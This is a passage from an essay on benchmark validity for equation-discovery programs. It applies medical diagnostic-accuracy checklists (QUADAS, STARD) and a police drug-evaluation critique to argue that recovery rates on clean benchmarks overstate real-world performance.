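### The checklists

Medical researchers have turned these corrections into two checklists. Reviewers use QUADAS to judge whether accuracy studies are biased, and STARD lists what researchers should report about their own studies.

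QUADAS-2 appeared in 2011 and has more than 12,000 citations, according to *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025). It covers patient selection, the index test, the reference standard, and flow and timing. The next table applies some of the questions in the *Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies-2 (QUADAS-2) checklist* to AI Feynman's test on its original 100 equations.

| Question | Answer for AI Feynman |
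|---|---|
| Did the researchers enrol a consecutive or random sample? | No, they favoured the most complex equations |
| Did they avoid a case-control design? | No, they used only known cases and had no controls |
| Did they avoid inappropriate exclusions? | Arguable, since they left out equations with derivatives or integrals |
| Do the cases match the intended use? | No, the data had no noise and no irrelevant variables |
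| Did they interpret the index test without knowing the right answers? | No, they had tuned the program on the same equations |
| Is the reference standard likely to be correct? | Yes, because each formula had generated its own data |

The last answer is better than almost any medical study could give. The others show only that the program's perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on new data, not that the program is poor. Udrescu and Tegmark later addressed one of the problems by testing it on 20 more equations.

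The current version, QUADAS-3, came out in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, whose researchers helped develop the tool, reviewers now begin by describing an ideal trial. They then choose which accuracy estimates to assess and judge each one separately, rather than giving the whole study a single assessment as before. An analysis domain replaces the flow and timing domain.

Both changes, comparing a study with an ideal trial and assessing each estimate separately, suit discovery methods. An ideal trial of a program meant for biologists might use every dataset from several biology laboratories, with the noise left in and the laws unknown to everyone involved. Reviewers could then judge any benchmark by how far it falls short of that trial. Assessing each estimate matters because papers on discovery methods often report many, and the recovery rate on clean data may be a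 badly biased forecast even when the rate on noisy data in the same paper is not.

An older extension called QUADAS-C deals with comparisons between tests. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* explains that the QUADAS-C criteria include whether each patient had all the tests or researchers assigned the tests at random. Discovery benchmarks usually do well on this point because every program can work on the same problems. The result of a fair comparison can still depend on the case mix, as when SR4MDL and TPSR switched order once the tables contained irrelevant variables.

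STARD dates from 2003, and the current general version is *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015). *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* describes it as a list of 30 items, including the intended use of the test, the cut-offs, whether those reading the test knew other results, and how the researchers handled missing data. Almost all of these items would make sense in a paper on equation discovery. The intended use might be the most valuable, because without it nobody can say whether the test problems were suitable.

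Making such a list compulsory seems to help. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use* compares articles in *Radiology* from 2015 with articles from 2019, when authors had to follow STARD. The share that reported whether the patients were a consecutive, random or convenience series rose from 56% (22 of 39) to 93% (25 of 27), though reporting may have been improving anyway. An author can satisfy this item by admitting to a convenience sample, but the admission lets readers allow for that weakness.

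STARD-AI, published in 2025, covers AI systems that make diagnoses. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, it adds items on where the data came from, how people labelled and processed them, how the developers built the algorithm, and whether anyone tested it on outside data. These items suit discovery methods based on language models, where the origin of the training data determines whether recall is possible. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* notes that the longer list may put people off using it and that AI may change faster than the guideline. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* mentions QUADAS-AI, a companion tool for judging bias in studies of diagnostic AI.

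STARD-AI and QUADAS-AI are about diagnosis, so they don't cover equivalent formulas written in different forms or data that follow no law. Equation discovery would need its own checklist, but most of the items could come from these two.

### A precedent from police work

A medical checklist can be useful outside medicine. In the United States, specially trained police officers examine drivers to judge whether drugs have impaired them and, if so, which kind, and prosecutors use these judgments in court. In *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation*, Kane (2013) applied the original 14-question QUADAS to the three studies that lawyers commonly cite as proof that the procedure works.

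In one laboratory study, volunteers took known doses of drugs. Officers recognised high doses more reliably than low ones. The accuracy the study highlighted came from doses three and six times the usual prescription, which makes it a simple case of spectrum bias.

A field study from the 1980s reported that when trained officers said a driver had taken drugs other than alcohol, blood tests confirmed it 94% of the time. But other officers had already arrested these drivers on suspicion of drug use, and the study had excluded anyone whose impairment wasn't apparent in a brief examination. Of the 173 drivers who remained, 162 had drugs in their blood. The trained officers said that all 173 had taken drugs, so the 94% was just the share of drivers in the sample who had drugs in their blood.

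Kane points out that tossing a coin would have given the same result. Officers who did so would on average accuse 86.5 of the 173 drivers, and 81 of those would have drugs in their blood, which is again 94%. The study could not measure how often officers accuse sober people, because researchers took blood only from drivers who seemed impaired, and almost none of them were sober.

As in this study, almost all the cases in rediscovery tests are positive. A program that always returns a formula will almost always be right that a law exists. Unlike the officers, it gets no credit for that alone, because the formula must also be correct. So a high recovery rate is evidence that a program can find laws, but not that it can tell whether a law exists.

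The police studies counted successes leniently, and tests of discovery methods can also be lenient. The 94% included cases in which an officer named one kind of drug and the laboratory found another. Counting those cases is like accepting any formula that fits well. In the third study, laboratory analysis "supported" the officers' decisions for 83.5% of the specimens, but an officer who named one drug correctly, named another wrongly and missed a third still counted as a success. By a stricter count, the officers were right about only 43% of the drivers. Accepting the true law anywhere in a program's list of formulas is similarly lenient.

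Even the reference standard was doubtful, because a blood or urine test shows that a drug is present, not that it impaired anyone's driving. Similarly, a close fit to the data is only indirect evidence that a formula is the correct scientific law.

Kane's review also has weaknesses. Kane worked alone, and another reviewer might have answered some questions differently. For example, Kane's table lists "no" for all three studies on whether the index test was read without knowledge of the reference standard, but according to the text, officers in both field studies gave their opinions before the laboratory results were available. The coin toss proves only that the study could not have shown any skill in the officers, not that they have none. That conclusion depends on simple arithmetic rather than one reviewer's judgment.

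### Where the comparison fails

Diagnostic studies can enrol a representative sample of patients because people see a doctor when they feel ill or when a screening programme invites them. Researchers can't sample undiscovered laws this way. They can sample datasets, but a dataset exists only because someone thought the measurements worth making, and nobody can list the laws that a better choice of measurements would have revealed.

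The reference standard is an even bigger obstacle. Confirming a new law may take years of experiments, whereas a biopsy takes days, and scientists are likely to do those experiments only for formulas that look promising. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* gives an extreme medical example, a study of appendicitis that included only children whose appendix surgeons had removed. Pain in the lower right of the abdomen had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 5%, because surgeons had seldom operated on children without it. If scientists check only the formulas that a program returns, they won't learn which laws it missed, and its recovery rate will look close to perfect.

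In the lung scan study, doctors faced the same difficulty because they were reluctant to perform angiograms on patients whose scans looked normal. The researchers followed 150 patients with normal or low-probability scans and no clear angiogram. None received treatment, and none developed a clot within a year. The counterpart in law discovery would be to wait and see whether anyone finds a law in the datasets for which a program returned nothing.

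A year would probably be too short, and stopping early introduces a bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a review of MRI scans for early multiple sclerosis, in which the reference standard was whether patients later developed the disease. Studies with shorter follow-up tended to overestimate sensitivity and underestimate specificity. One would expect the same bias with laws. The laws that scientists confirm within two years will mostly be obvious ones, which the program is most likely to have found. Some of its correct but less obvious formulas will still be unconfirmed and may count as false alarms.

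The reference standard can also be worse than the method. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* calls an imperfect gold standard a "copper standard" and points out that a new test can never look better than the old one if researchers treat the old one as the truth. A program that found a small, real correction to a textbook law would be marked wrong. If the method and the standard tend to make the same mistakes, the method will look better than it is. That could happen when one language model proposes a law and another, trained on mostly the same books, grades it. Deception detectors have the most serious form of the problem, since researchers often can't label the test cases at all.

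For conditions without a gold standard, the same textbook advises doctors to consider which decisions a test is meant to inform, and to look for signs that predict how patients will respond to treatment. A scientist could similarly ask whether a formula predicts the outcome of new experiments, preferably ones where rival formulas give different answers. This is a practical but incomplete substitute for a gold standard, since strong models in SCIGAME often predicted well without finding the exact law.

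Finally, discovery methods have no agreed scale for how plainly a law shows in the data, whereas doctors can use the stage of a cancer or the level of antibodies. The noise limit that Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues derived comes closest, because the noise in a dataset can be expressed as a fraction of it. But the limit depends on the law's length and number of constants, which are unknown until the law is found. It also doesn't measure how difficult a law is for a particular program to find, only when the law becomes impossible to identify.

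Some features of a dataset are visible in advance, such as the number of rows and columns, the range of the values and, if measurements were repeated, the size of the measurement error. Researchers could sort benchmark problems and real datasets by these features, then reweight the benchmark results to match the mix of real datasets. This would give only a rough forecast, because formula length has a large effect and isn't known in advance.

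### Partial substitutes

Simulated data let researchers measure how quickly a method fails as cases become less clear, although they can't replace undiscovered laws. Researchers could test a method on each law at several noise levels, from none to beyond the theoretical limit, and report the recovery rate at each. The noise should resemble the errors of real instruments, including errors that drift or affect several measurements together.

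They could do the same with irrelevant variables, adding one, then three, then ten. These variables should have sensible units and sizes, and some should be correlated with the relevant ones. A fixed share of the datasets, perhaps a third, should follow no simple law, and neither the program nor the people running it should know which ones.

The closest equivalent to consecutive enrolment would be to include every dataset that a laboratory brings to a discovery method over a set period, such as a year. Before each run, someone would record the visible features of the data and what the scientists already suspected. The team would hold back part of the data, lock the program's settings and record whatever the program returned, even if it returned nothing. Scientists would then run new experiments to test a random selection of the results, promising or not.

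This would still miss laws in data that nobody collected, and most results would remain unconfirmed for a long time. But it would quickly provide an estimate of the case mix in actual use, which benchmarks lack. Nobody needs to know the true laws to make that estimate, as long as the categories depend only on features visible in advance.

If the laboratory brings 50 datasets in the year and 30 are of the kind for which the method recovers 5% of laws, the estimated share of that kind is 60%, with a margin of error from about 45% to 74%. If the other datasets are split between clear and moderate as in the reweighting example, the forecast recovery rate is 23%, with a range of about 17% to 30%. This forecast applies only to datasets that have a simple law, and another laboratory might have a very different mix. Even so, it would be a much better estimate for that laboratory than the benchmark's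 64.5%.
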